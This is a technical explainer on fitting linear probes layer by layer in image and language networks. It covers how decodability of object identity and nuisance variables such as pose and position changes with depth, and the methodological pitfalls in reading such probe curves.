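# Linear probes at every layer: how object and nuisance information change with depth, and what this says about the number of layers needed

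## What is a nuisance variable, and what does it mean to decode one linearly?

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression fitted to the internal activity of a trained neural network, one layer at a time, to find out what information is easy to read from each layer. For example, in a network that names the object in a photograph, a probe on the third layer might predict the object's name, or something the network wasn't trained to output, such as the object's position in the frame or the direction it faces. A probe curve plots the probe's score on held-out images against the layer.

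Researchers have used such curves to argue about why deep networks work, and in particular why they are deep. In *A Probabilistic Theory of Deep Learning*, Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2015) reported that the curves for position and pose rose over the early layers of a small network and fell over the later ones, and they took this as strong evidence that depth is necessary. To judge that claim, we need to know how the curves for identity and for incidental properties like position behave in networks generally, and whether the shape of any such curve can show how many layers a network needs.

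### A network as a series of re-representations

A deep network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values, the last holds one score per category, and the lists in between represent the same image in other forms. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each layer, which is the length of the list it outputs.

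AlexNet and VGG-16, two older image classifiers common in probing studies, are built almost entirely from four operations. A convolution slides a set of small linear filters across its input and produces one new map per filter. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small patch, so shifting the image slightly often doesn't change the output. A fully connected layer multiplies its whole input by a matrix of weights, so every output can depend on every input.

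Newer designs also use residual connections and transformer blocks. A residual connection adds a layer's input x back to its output, giving x + r(x), so the layer computes only the correction r. A transformer block is the repeating unit of most current language models and many vision models. It mixes information between positions with an operation called attention, then passes each position through a small fully connected network, with a residual connection around each step.

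### Identity, nuisance and the choice of task

Patel and colleagues write an image as

I = R(c, g) + noise

where c is the identity of the object, g collects everything else that affects its appearance (position, pose, size, lighting), and R is a rendering function, which one can picture as a computer graphics engine of the kind Pixar uses. The variable c is the task target, the thing the network's training rewards it for predicting. The components of g are nuisance variables: they change the input and leave the correct answer alone. Nothing restricts the scheme to pictures. In speech recognition c might be a phoneme, g the speaker's volume, pitch, speed and accent, and R(c, g) the resulting sound wave.

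A classifier that models both c and g as varying has to account for g. It can sum the probability of the image over all possible values of g, or use the single value of g that best explains the image, and then choose the most likely c. Both procedures marginalise over g, so the classifier outputs only its choice of c.

The model treats the object class c and the nuisance variables g as independent, which Patel and colleagues call a convenient approximation. In practice the two can be related. People have trouble telling upside-down faces apart, for instance, and photographs tend to show planes in the sky and cars on the ground. This complicates probing, because if planes usually appear high in the frame, a probe can predict vertical position partly from the fact that the object is a plane, even if the layer doesn't encode position separately.

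*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives a stricter definition. A variable n is a nuisance for a task y if it affects the data but has zero mutual information with y, meaning that knowing one does not reduce uncertainty about the other. By this definition, height in the frame is not a nuisance in a collection where planes fly high, because it helps predict the answer. The paper also proves that for any task with discrete answers, there is some n, independent of y, such that the data are a deterministic function of y and n. A split into target and nuisance therefore always exists mathematically for such tasks. However, this n may not correspond to a named property like pose, and researchers can only probe for properties that somebody has labelled.

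Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the task. A robot that has to pick up a mug must know which way the handle points, while a system that only has to name the object should give the same answer for every orientation. Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015), in *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs*, argue that pose estimation and categorisation place conflicting demands on a representation. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, adds that it is often hard to know in advance which variations will matter, since the same features may be used for several tasks.

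One aim is invariance, which means that the activations do not change when the nuisance variable changes. An invariant layer is useless to the robot. Another aim is disentangling, which means re-representing the input so that each factor, including nuisance variables, can be read out linearly. Both systems could use a disentangled layer.

### Linear separability and object manifolds

A layer with N units represents each image as a point in N-dimensional space. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the total. The points where the total is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and an ordinary plane in three. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. For a quantity such as an angle, linear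 regression uses the weighted sum itself as the prediction. The linearly decodable information about a variable is what these linear probes can predict about it from a layer's activations.

Using only linear readers makes sense because a classifying network ends in a linear classifier, which could use a linearly readable variable as it stands. DiCarlo and Cox (2007) point out in *Untangling invariant object recognition* that a single neuron in the brain could plausibly compute a thresholded weighted sum of its inputs.

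Their paper also gave the picture that most later work uses. Each glimpse produces a pattern of activity across roughly a million retinal ganglion cells, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per cell. As a face turns left and right or up and down, the point moves over a curved two-dimensional surface. Changes in size, position and lighting add further dimensions. The whole surface is the face's manifold, and recognising the face means telling its manifold from those of all other objects.

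DiCarlo and Cox rendered two faces, "Joe" and "Sam", as images of 120 by 120 pixels with only mild changes of pose, position, scale and lighting. The two manifolds were so tangled that no flat cut could separate Joe from Sam. They did not cross, however, but lay against each other like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The pixels therefore contain the information needed to tell the faces apart, but in what DiCarlo and Cox call a "badly formatted" form. They argue that the brain's visual pathway untangles the manifolds step by step. They cite an experiment in which linear classifiers reading about 200 neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of that pathway, identified an object's category despite changes in its position and size. The same classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Their well-known drawing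 of the untangled faces is weaker evidence, because it comes from simulated neurons that they had given the right tuning, and they say they did not know how to compute such responses from real images.

Untangling can happen in two ways. Each manifold may shrink to a point, so that every image of Joe produces identical activations and his pose is lost, or it may flatten into a smooth sheet that keeps pose as a direction along it. Bakry and colleagues distinguish four cases, in which manifolds are either separable or tangled and either preserved or collapsed. A probe for identity scores perfectly in both separable cases, so telling them apart requires a probe for the nuisance variable. The useful studies therefore measure both identity and the nuisance variable.

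One layer can keep both identity and pose readable if it has enough dimensions. DiCarlo and Cox construct five flat manifolds in a seven-dimensional space. Some directions of view separate individual objects cleanly from the rest, while another lines up the poses of all five. The conflict that Bakry and colleagues describe is therefore not logically necessary.

Keeping information about pose and position still reduces the number of objects a layer can separate linearly. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate this effect. Suppose a layer of N units contains P object manifolds, divided at random into two groups. When P and N are both large, a hyperplane almost certainly separates the groups if P/N is below a critical value, called the layer's classification capacity, and almost certainly none does if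 P/N is above it. The capacity is highest, at 2 objects per unit, when every manifold has shrunk to a point. If each manifold instead extends without limit through a randomly oriented flat space of D dimensions, the capacity is 1/(D + 1/2), or 0.4 when two degrees of freedom remain. Training on object names alone does not directly reward a network for keeping pose and position.

### How decodability can grow when information cannot

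All this talk of layers making identity easier to read seems to collide with a theorem. The data processing inequality concerns any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y. In such a chain MI(X; Z) ≤ MI(X; Y). A network is a chain of this sort: the object determines the image, the image determines the first layer, the first layer determines the second. No layer can therefore hold more information about the object than the layer before it, or than the pixels. The same goes for position, pose and every other part of g. (Residual connections need some care, as Achille and Soatto note, because information can travel around a layer. Whole residual blocks still form a chain.)

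Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that whether a photograph of the savannah shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and that the pixels already contain it. Yet they found that linear classifiers did better on deeper layers. To explain how this is possible, they print a picture of a lion next to a hex dump, which shows the raw bytes of an image file as rows of digits and letters. By their account, the dump holds more information than the picture, but only the picture would warn a person in time to run. Entropy does not measure how much computation it takes to extract information, and a linear probe can do very little computation.

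The same thing happens in a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is an image with two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1). The target c is whether the pixels differ, a crude form of edge detection, and the nuisance g is whether the left pixel is bright. One layer with two ReLU units computes h₁ = ReLU(left + right) and h₂ = ReLU(left + right − 1).

| Left, right | c: pixels differ? | g: left bright? | h₁, h₂ |
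|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | no | yes | 2, 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | no | 1, 0 |

No straight line separates the raw pixels of the two images with an edge from those of the two without, and the best linear classifier gets three of the four right. On the hidden layer, the weighted sum h₁ − 2h₂ equals 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise, so a linear classifier gets all four. If the four images are equally likely, the information about c stays at one bit. The nuisance g becomes harder to decode. A probe reads it perfectly from the pixels but gets only three in four from the hidden layer, because that layer maps the last two images to the same point, and the information about g drops from one bit to half a bit. The inequality holds in both cases. The ReLUs are essential here because two linear layers in a row amount to a single matrix multiplication, and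 a linear probe can in principle do no better after a matrix multiplication than before it.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea exact. It defines the usable information that X carries about Y, for a family V of permitted predictors, as the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when a predictor from V can use X. If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it equals the R² of linear regression (the share of variance explained) multiplied by the variance of Y. A regression probe therefore measures the information that a linear predictor can use. Processing X can increase usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. For example, decrypting a message adds nothing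 to its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but makes much more of that information usable to someone who could not break the cipher.

Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, while *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies their measure to datasets, says that processing makes existing information more usable and so does not violate the theorem. The two descriptions differ only in wording, because the theorem is about mutual information, which is not what the probe measures. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also attribute the apparent paradox to classical information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

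Real networks can make identity linearly decodable without discarding the rest of the image. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier in which every step before the final averaging and projection onto the categories has an exact inverse. Running the network backwards recovered photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark of a thousand categories, with a relative error of about three parts in a million. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 26.7%, against 24.7% for an ordinary residual network of similar size. When they fitted linear classifiers for 100 of the categories at successive depths, accuracy rose through the invertible network much as it did through the ordinary one.

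Position and pose remain fully recoverable at every invertible stage of such a network, so a falling probe score for either must mean that the variable is now in a form a linear probe can't use. In a network with pooling, a falling score could also mean that the information has been lost.

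## How is a probe fitted at each layer, and what can distort the result?

Fitting a linear probe takes a few lines of code, but comparing scores across layers is harder. Layers differ in width, scale and spatial layout, and any of these differences can change the score even when two layers represent the variable equally well.

### The procedure

Researchers train the network first and then freeze it, so that fitting the probes cannot change its weights. They run labelled images through it and record h_k, the list of activations at layer k, for each image. For a variable with separate classes, such as object category, Alain and Bengio fit

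f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class and b one constant per class. The expression in brackets gives a score for each class. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe assigned to the correct class. This problem is convex: it has no false minima for the fitting to get stuck in, so a poor score is not the result of an unlucky start.

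For a continuous variable y, such as horizontal position, the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (y − w·h_k − b)² + α‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error over the training images. The second penalises large weights, and α sets how heavily. The last step is to score the probe on images not used to fit it. The whole procedure is then repeated at the next layer.

A probe's accuracy has to be interpreted relative to chance. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) probed networks that take an image of a group of arrow-shaped birds and output the direction the central bird points. There are four directions, so guessing scores 25%. The 27% accuracy they found in the first layer therefore means that almost no information about direction was readable there. The birds also appear in seven layouts, for which guessing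 scores about 14%, so the raw accuracies for direction and layout are not comparable.

For regression the standard score is R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the mean). It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than guessing the mean, and it can fall far below zero on new data. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, got an R² of −58.8 when they fitted a probe to scenes in one drawing style and tested it on another. The activations had a different scale in the second style, so the predictions were on the wrong scale. For that test they reported the correlation instead, which ignores scale.

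A linear probe that predicts an angle as a single number treats 359° and 1° as 358 degrees apart, although they are almost the same pose. Predicting sin θ and cos θ as two separate targets and recovering the angle from the pair avoids this problem. Kutluozen and colleagues do this for cyclic variables. In an earlier test, they left hue as a single number, and the plots of predicted against true hue bent at both ends because a linear function cannot jump from 1 back to 0. The right targets also depend on the object's symmetry. A plain square looks the same every 90°, so a probe can predict sin 4θ and cos 4θ from its picture, but not sin θ or cos θ.

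### Which images to hold out

Suppose a dataset has fifty views of each of twenty chairs. A random split puts views of every chair in both the training and test sets, so most test images have a near-duplicate in the training set. A probe with enough weights can then score well by learning how each chair looks from each side, even if no direction in the layer represents pose in general. Holding out whole chairs prevents this because the probe must predict the pose of chairs that were not in its training set.

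Kutluozen and colleagues use two variants of this split. When the same scene exists in two drawing styles, they put both versions in the same half. On other image sets, they hold out half of the combinations of two variables in a checkerboard pattern, so the probe trains on every value of each variable but not every pairing. Jaffe and colleagues go further and fit a probe for the central bird's direction on only one layout, then test it on the other six. Its accuracy on those six was near chance in the early layers and rose steadily with depth.

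A probe can also succeed by using a different variable that is correlated with the one of interest. In half of Jaffe and colleagues' images, the surrounding birds, called flankers, point the same way as the central one, so a probe could get the central bird's direction from the flankers. The researchers therefore probed only the images where the directions differ. Even there, a probe using only the flankers' direction could rule out one answer and score 33% instead of the 25% expected by chance, but this gain is small compared with the later layers' score of 97%.

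### Choices that change the shape of a curve

Early convolutional layers have many activations, so a probe that reads them all needs many weights. In Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, Alain and Bengio counted a few million activations in each of the first few layers, enough to make one probe's weights take up several gigabytes. To shrink the probe, they suggest reading a fixed random subset of the activations or averaging each channel (the map that one filter produces) over its height and width, which leaves one number per channel.

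Averaging does little harm to a probe for category, but it can remove position before the probe is fitted. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so when an object moves, its responses move across the map with it and their average stays the same. A position probe fitted to the averages may then fail on a layer that encodes position exactly. Taking each channel's maximum, as Jaffe and colleagues did in their convolutional layers, has the same effect. They found that position became easier to decode up to the second-to-last layer and slightly harder in the last. Some of that rise could come from their readout, because position can still leak into a channel's maximum through the image borders, and their influence spreads inward with every convolution.

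In transformers, the activations at each image patch can carry information about location, so averaging them has mixed effects. Kutluozen and colleagues compared the average over all patches with the single summary token in DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. The average gave a higher R² for the positions of small animals (0.91 against 0.87) but a lower one for the positions of larger human figures (0.77 against 0.89).

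A probe's performance can also rise with depth just because the layers get wider, which gives the probe more features to combine. After averaging, Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50, a fifty-layer classifier with residual connections, had 256 inputs in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. Jaffe and colleagues' networks widen from 64 channels to 1,024 units. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that if a variable is a sufficiently smooth function of the image, a linear probe can predict it to any accuracy from a wide enough layer of random features. The width their proof requires grows in proportion to the number of variables and in inverse proportion to the error allowed. In a simulation with two variables, about a hundred random units were enough for an R² close to 1. To guard against this effect, one can reduce every layer to the same number of features or compare the results with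 those from an untrained network of the same shape.

A fixed ridge penalty α constrains the probe more at layers with small activations, because predicting a variable from small activations takes large weights, which ridge regression penalises. With α = 1, Kutluozen and colleagues got an average R² of 0.33 for object positions from a DINOv3 with random weights. When they chose α by cross-validation, which tries several values on held-out parts of the training data, this doubled to 0.66, while the trained model's R² rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The random features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones, which explains why the choice of α affected them more. The layers of a single network can also differ in scale, so anyone who uses the same α throughout should at least standardise the activations first, as Jaffe and colleagues did.

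The number of training images matters most when it is small compared with the number of units. If a layer has more units than there are training images, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only held-out scores are meaningful. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which trained and untrained language networks scored almost the same when the probes had plenty of training data. The trained networks scored clearly higher only when the probes had less training data.

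### Baselines and control tasks

A probe can score well even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small digit-reading network before any training. Kutluozen and colleagues drew simple cartoon faces and found that a randomly initialised DINOv3 matched the trained one on the position and size of the face, with R² above 0.85. On the shape of the eyes and mouth, the untrained model scored at most 0.23, while the trained model scored between 0.67 and 0.99. Large, simple nuisance variables such as position pass through almost any network, so a high score for them is not evidence of learning.

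It also helps to probe the pixels themselves. In Kutluozen and colleagues' main test scenes, where people and animals each move within their own lane, a linear probe on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, compared with 0.91 for the trained DINOv3. In such a case, the curve for position can only fall if it starts from the pixels, but it might well rise if it starts from a spatially averaged first layer.

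A **shuffled-label control** refits the probe on randomly permuted labels and measures its score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which used regression probes on geographical facts, repeats this ten times and reports 1 − (probe error / average error on shuffled labels), so 0 means the probe does no better than with shuffled labels. Shuffling within groups is a stricter test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict whether copying a language model's internal state into another run will succeed. States from earlier in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffles labels among states from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels.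 All 50 probes scored better than this control. The equivalent for images would be to shuffle pose labels among images of the same object.

**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe finds structure in a layer or learns the task by itself. They used ELMo, a language network from 2018, and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

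A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap (selectivity) of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it memorised far more for a gain of only 0.1 points on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised it from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real labels by 0.1 points. Memorised labels don't help with words that never appeared in training, so holding out whole words would also stop a probe from scoring well by memorising, as holding out whole chairs does.

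*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to concerns about probe capacity, but the measure has a known weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that scored 74% on random labels, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a layer cannot contain random labels. Each word always gets the same random label, and language networks represent which word is in the input.

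**Description length.** Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort of reaching it. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block without any compression. Both then fit the same probe to that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They refit on everything sent so far and continue. With K classes the total cost is

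t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe fitted to all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. If the variable is laid out simply, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the message is short. Voita and Titov also tried a second method, which charges for the bits needed to describe the probe's own weights, and the two agreed. The table gives their results for ELMo, using the second method and a probe with two hidden layers.

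| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words) | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 | 163 kbit | 267 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 | 85 kbit | 470 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 | 103 kbit | 612 kbit |

In layer 1, accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random labels are less than six points apart, yet the random labels take more than five times as many bits, so description length separates real structure from memorisation much more clearly. Accuracy and description length are best at layer 1, but selectivity is highest at layer 2, as it was in Hewitt and Liang's own comparison. Selectivity rises because individual words get harder to recognise with depth, which lowers accuracy on the random labels by more than accuracy on the real labels falls. Since selectivity is the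 difference between these two accuracies, it is worth looking at both curves.

Xu and colleagues defined usable information as the reduction in prediction loss available to a given family of predictors. It has a conditional version that suits nuisance variables. As *Data Checklist* describes, this version can factor out an attribute by measuring how much a layer adds when the predictor already has that attribute. For example, if planes usually appear high in the image, one can give the predictor the object's category and measure only what the layer adds about the object's vertical position.

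### Weak probes and strong probes

Alain and Bengio compared their linear probes to thermometers that take readings in many places at once. Hewitt and Liang instead compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. On both views, the probe should be simple so that a good score can be attributed to the layer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the reverse. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R holds about a property T, then the quantity of interest is the mutual information I(T; R), and any probe gives a lower bound on it:

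I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (cross-entropy of the probe)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before one looks at the layer. The shortfall equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probe's predicted probabilities and the true ones. A better probe always tightens the bound, so one should use the best available, however complex. They therefore reject Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the layer encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, since there is no difference in terms of information.

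The argument is valid, but Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that it has an awkward consequence. They show that BERT, a widely used language network, almost certainly gives every sentence its own distinct activations. Its activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence does, and measuring that information reveals nothing about what BERT has done. They conclude that the field needs a formal account of how easy information is to extract. In place of control tasks, they compare a word's activations in context with a version that has the context removed. For parts of speech, BERT beat this control in only five of eleven languages. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, later showed that the two kinds of control have the same error, apart from terms that do not matter, and that they select much the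 same probes in practice.

The case for weak probes is stronger for curves over depth. A perfect probe's curve could never rise, because of the data processing inequality, so only a limited probe can show a variable becoming easier to extract. Strong probes are useful when a curve falls.

### Lost information or a changed format?

Suppose a layer has one unit that holds the category c, coded as +1 or −1, and another that holds the product c × x, where x is the object's position relative to the centre. Multiplying the two units recovers x, since c × c × x = x. But if the two categories are equally common and position does not depend on category, neither unit correlates with x, and the best linear probe has an R² of 0. If a linear probe could read x from the previous layer, its score falls to 0 at this one even though no information about x has been lost. In the terms of *Bridging Functional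 and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), such a layer is high in total information about x and low in usable information.

A stronger probe can detect this. In the example, a probe that can multiply two activations recovers x perfectly. If the stronger probe succeeds where the linear one fails, the information is still there but its format has changed. If both fail, the information may be gone, or the stronger probe may still be too weak.

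Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, ran this kind of comparison on nine image classifiers. They used a convolution's output at each position to reconstruct the small patch of activations it reads there. Their decoders were a linear map and the same map with a small nonlinear network added, in three sizes, again scored by R². In seven of the nine networks, the linear decoder's reconstruction was nearly perfect at the first layer whose filters cover more than one pixel, but its score fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the last such layer. In EfficientNet-B0, the score rose at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79.

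The best predictor of the score was how much a layer compresses its input, measured as the number of directions that account for 98% of the variation in the patches divided by the number of output channels. Four similar layers of ResNet-50 had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 and scores of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively. In layers where the ratio was below one, larger decoders did not improve the score. In layers with higher ratios, the score often kept rising as the decoder grew, so some of the information the linear decoder missed was still there in another form. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds.

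They also replaced each layer's weights with random ones, keeping its input the same. The random weights preserved slightly more on average than the trained ones in 10 of 13 trained networks, with differences ranging from 0.10 in favour of random weights to 0.04 in favour of trained ones. Most of the loss therefore comes from the shape of the layers and the signals that reach them, and only a little from the trained weights. A falling curve for position or pose needs the same check before the fall can be attributed to learning.

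These results are only indirect evidence about nuisance variables. Each layer's score is relative to its own input, so a late layer can score high even if earlier layers lost a lot of information. Because patches overlap, the full feature map can retain information that a single output has lost. R² also gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be pose. In exact calculations for two of the four ResNet-18 layers tested, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at low noise but still allowed a better reconstruction.

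### Does a high score show a linear representation?

Kutluozen and colleagues show that a probe can succeed even when the network has not organised its activations around the variable. For example, in a layer with 100 units of equal variance, two units might hold an object's coordinates while the other 98 hold unrelated information. A probe would recover the coordinates perfectly, even though they account for only 2% of the variation in the layer.

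Their main test reverses the probe by predicting the activations from the variables. They call the share of the activations' total variance that this explains "reverse predictivity", and it is 0.02 in the 100-unit layer. They applied the test to DINOv3 on 20,000 computer-drawn scenes, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style. Each scene had four people and two animals, and there were twelve coordinates to predict.

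| DINOv3, summary token | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from activations, R² (fixed α) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Positions from activations, R² (cross-validated α) | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Activations from positions, R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Twelve coordinates can explain at most as much variance as the layer's twelve most variable directions contain. In the underwater scenes, they explained 35% of that maximum for the trained model and 5% for the random one. The trained model's directions also transferred better between styles. Using the average over patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, while for random weights it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Training therefore adds structure aligned with position, but most of the layer's variance comes from other sources. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models predicted positions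 better, but positions explained a smaller share of their variance.

The backward test also has limits. On dSprites, a set of images of white shapes on black, the random network scored 0.61 and the trained one 0.09, because the images contain so little that a random network's activations vary mostly with the shape's position and size. For two of the six pairings of a model with an image set, which network scored higher depended on how the researchers had coded the variables. All the main results also concern a model's final layer, so they are a reason for caution about the height of a probe curve but give no information about its shape.

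### Single units and whole layers

Some studies measure the information in individual units instead of fitting a probe to the whole layer, and the two methods can give curves of different shapes for the same variable. Jaffe and colleagues built 75 networks, each with six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They fitted each network to one person's choices and reaction times in the bird game, including that person's errors.

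The linear probe's accuracy for the central bird's direction, which was the task target, rose from 27% in the first layer to at least 97% in the fourth and stayed high. The researchers also sorted each unit's activity into ten bins, computed its mutual information with the direction, and averaged this over units. Unlike probe accuracy, the average followed an inverted U over the convolutional layers, rising to the fourth layer and falling over the next two. It then jumped in the fully connected layer.

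For example, suppose one unit holds c + 10g and another holds c − 10g, where c is the target and g is an unrelated variable. Each unit alone mostly reflects g and has little information about c, but their sum is 2c, so a linear probe can read the target perfectly. In the middle layers of Jaffe and colleagues' networks, many units responded to a single direction. In the fifth and sixth layers, fewer did, and the activity spread over many more dimensions. A fall in average single-unit information is therefore weak evidence that a layer has discarded a variable.

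The single-unit measure rose and then fell for every nuisance variable. The probe curves for the flankers' direction and the layout did the same, though the flankers' direction remained easy to decode even in late layers.

### Decodable and used

A probe can decode information that the network does not use. The network's score for a category is v·h plus a constant, where h is the last hidden layer's activations and v is that category's list of weights. If turning an object changes h by δ, and v·δ = 0 for every category, then a probe can decode the object's pose perfectly from h even though the pose has no effect on any output.

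Jaffe and colleagues found a case of this kind in practice. People make more mistakes when the flankers point the wrong way, and some of the networks inherited this weakness more than others. The flankers' direction was not easier to decode in the more distractible networks at any layer, although one would expect it to be. From the fourth layer on, the extra errors correlated instead with the angle between the directions that the probes used for the flankers and those they used for the central bird. Networks in which these were closer to perpendicular made fewer extra errors. This is a correlation across 75 networks, and the researchers did not alter any activations to see whether the errors changed.

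Testing directly whether the network uses a variable requires an intervention, and three are common. Ablation removes the variable by replacing the activation vector h with h − (w·h)w/‖w‖², where w is the probe's direction. One then runs the remaining layers and checks whether the network's accuracy drops by more than it does after removing a random direction. Patching runs the network on two images, such as the same mug facing left and right, and copies the part of the activations that encodes pose from one run into the other. Steering adds a multiple of w to the activations, and one checks whether the output changes to match.

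Interventions in the middle of a network matter most for the argument about depth. A network might compute an object's pose in its third layer, use it to identify the object, and not use it later. Removing pose information at the third layer would then impair recognition, but removing it at the last layer would not. If removing it doesn't impair recognition at any layer, the rise in the pose curve was a by-product.

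None of these tests is conclusive alone. Pose may also be encoded along directions that the first probe missed, so researchers fit a new probe after each removal and repeat until no probe can recover pose. The removed direction may also carry some information about identity, in which case recognition may suffer from losing that information rather than from losing pose. Edited activations can also be unlike any that the network produces from real images. Kutluozen and colleagues expect this last problem to be worst where a variable accounts for little of a layer's variance. In those cases, they expect steering along a probe's direction to work on familiar images and degrade on unfamiliar ones, but they have not yet tested this.

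## Does object identity become easier to decode with every layer?

In networks trained to classify objects, object identity becomes easier to decode with almost every layer. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. The probe on the input misclassified 99% of held-out images, barely better than the 99.9% expected from guessing, while the probe on the sixteenth and last residual block misclassified 31%.

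### The original probe curves

| Residual blocks | Channels | Error at first of these blocks | Error at last of these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one point. Each probe read one average per channel, so later probes had more inputs, but this can't explain most of the improvement. Of the 68-point drop from the input to the last block, 53 points came between blocks of the same width, and the error rose at the eighth block even though the width doubled there. Extra width may have helped at block 14, where the error dropped ten points.

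The averaging probably lowers probe accuracy in the early layers, because it discards the arrangement of edges, which helps to identify an object. Without the averaging, accuracy may start higher and rise less steeply with depth.

For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave each of 17 probes a fixed random set of 1,000 activations from its layer. They again found an almost perfectly steady improvement with depth. The comparison between layers is rough because 1,000 activations are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but about one in 426 of a layer with 426,320. They saw no simple way to make it fair, but 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 activations, so most of the probes worked under similar conditions.

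Their third network, a small classifier for MNIST's handwritten digits, had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They put probes before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. Before training, the random weights already lowered the probes' error, and the first ReLU lowered it most. After training, the error fell at every step except the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly just before the ReLU.

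That rise is less odd than it looks, because convolutions and fully connected layers are linear before their ReLUs, and a linear step cannot in principle improve a linear probe. Where a probe did improve after a convolution, the new representation must have made the right weights easier to find from a limited number of images.

### Why steady improvement is not guaranteed

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss measured at the output, which directly pushes the last layer to make the categories linearly separable. Alain and Bengio point out that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

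A network could make object identity harder to decode in its middle layers and still classify perfectly. For example, a layer could replace the category c with two units, s and c × s, where s is another feature that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in either category. A linear probe for c would then drop to chance, because the product hides c as it hid position in the earlier example. One more ReLU layer can recover c from whether the two units have the same sign, so the final loss is the same as if c had passed straight through.

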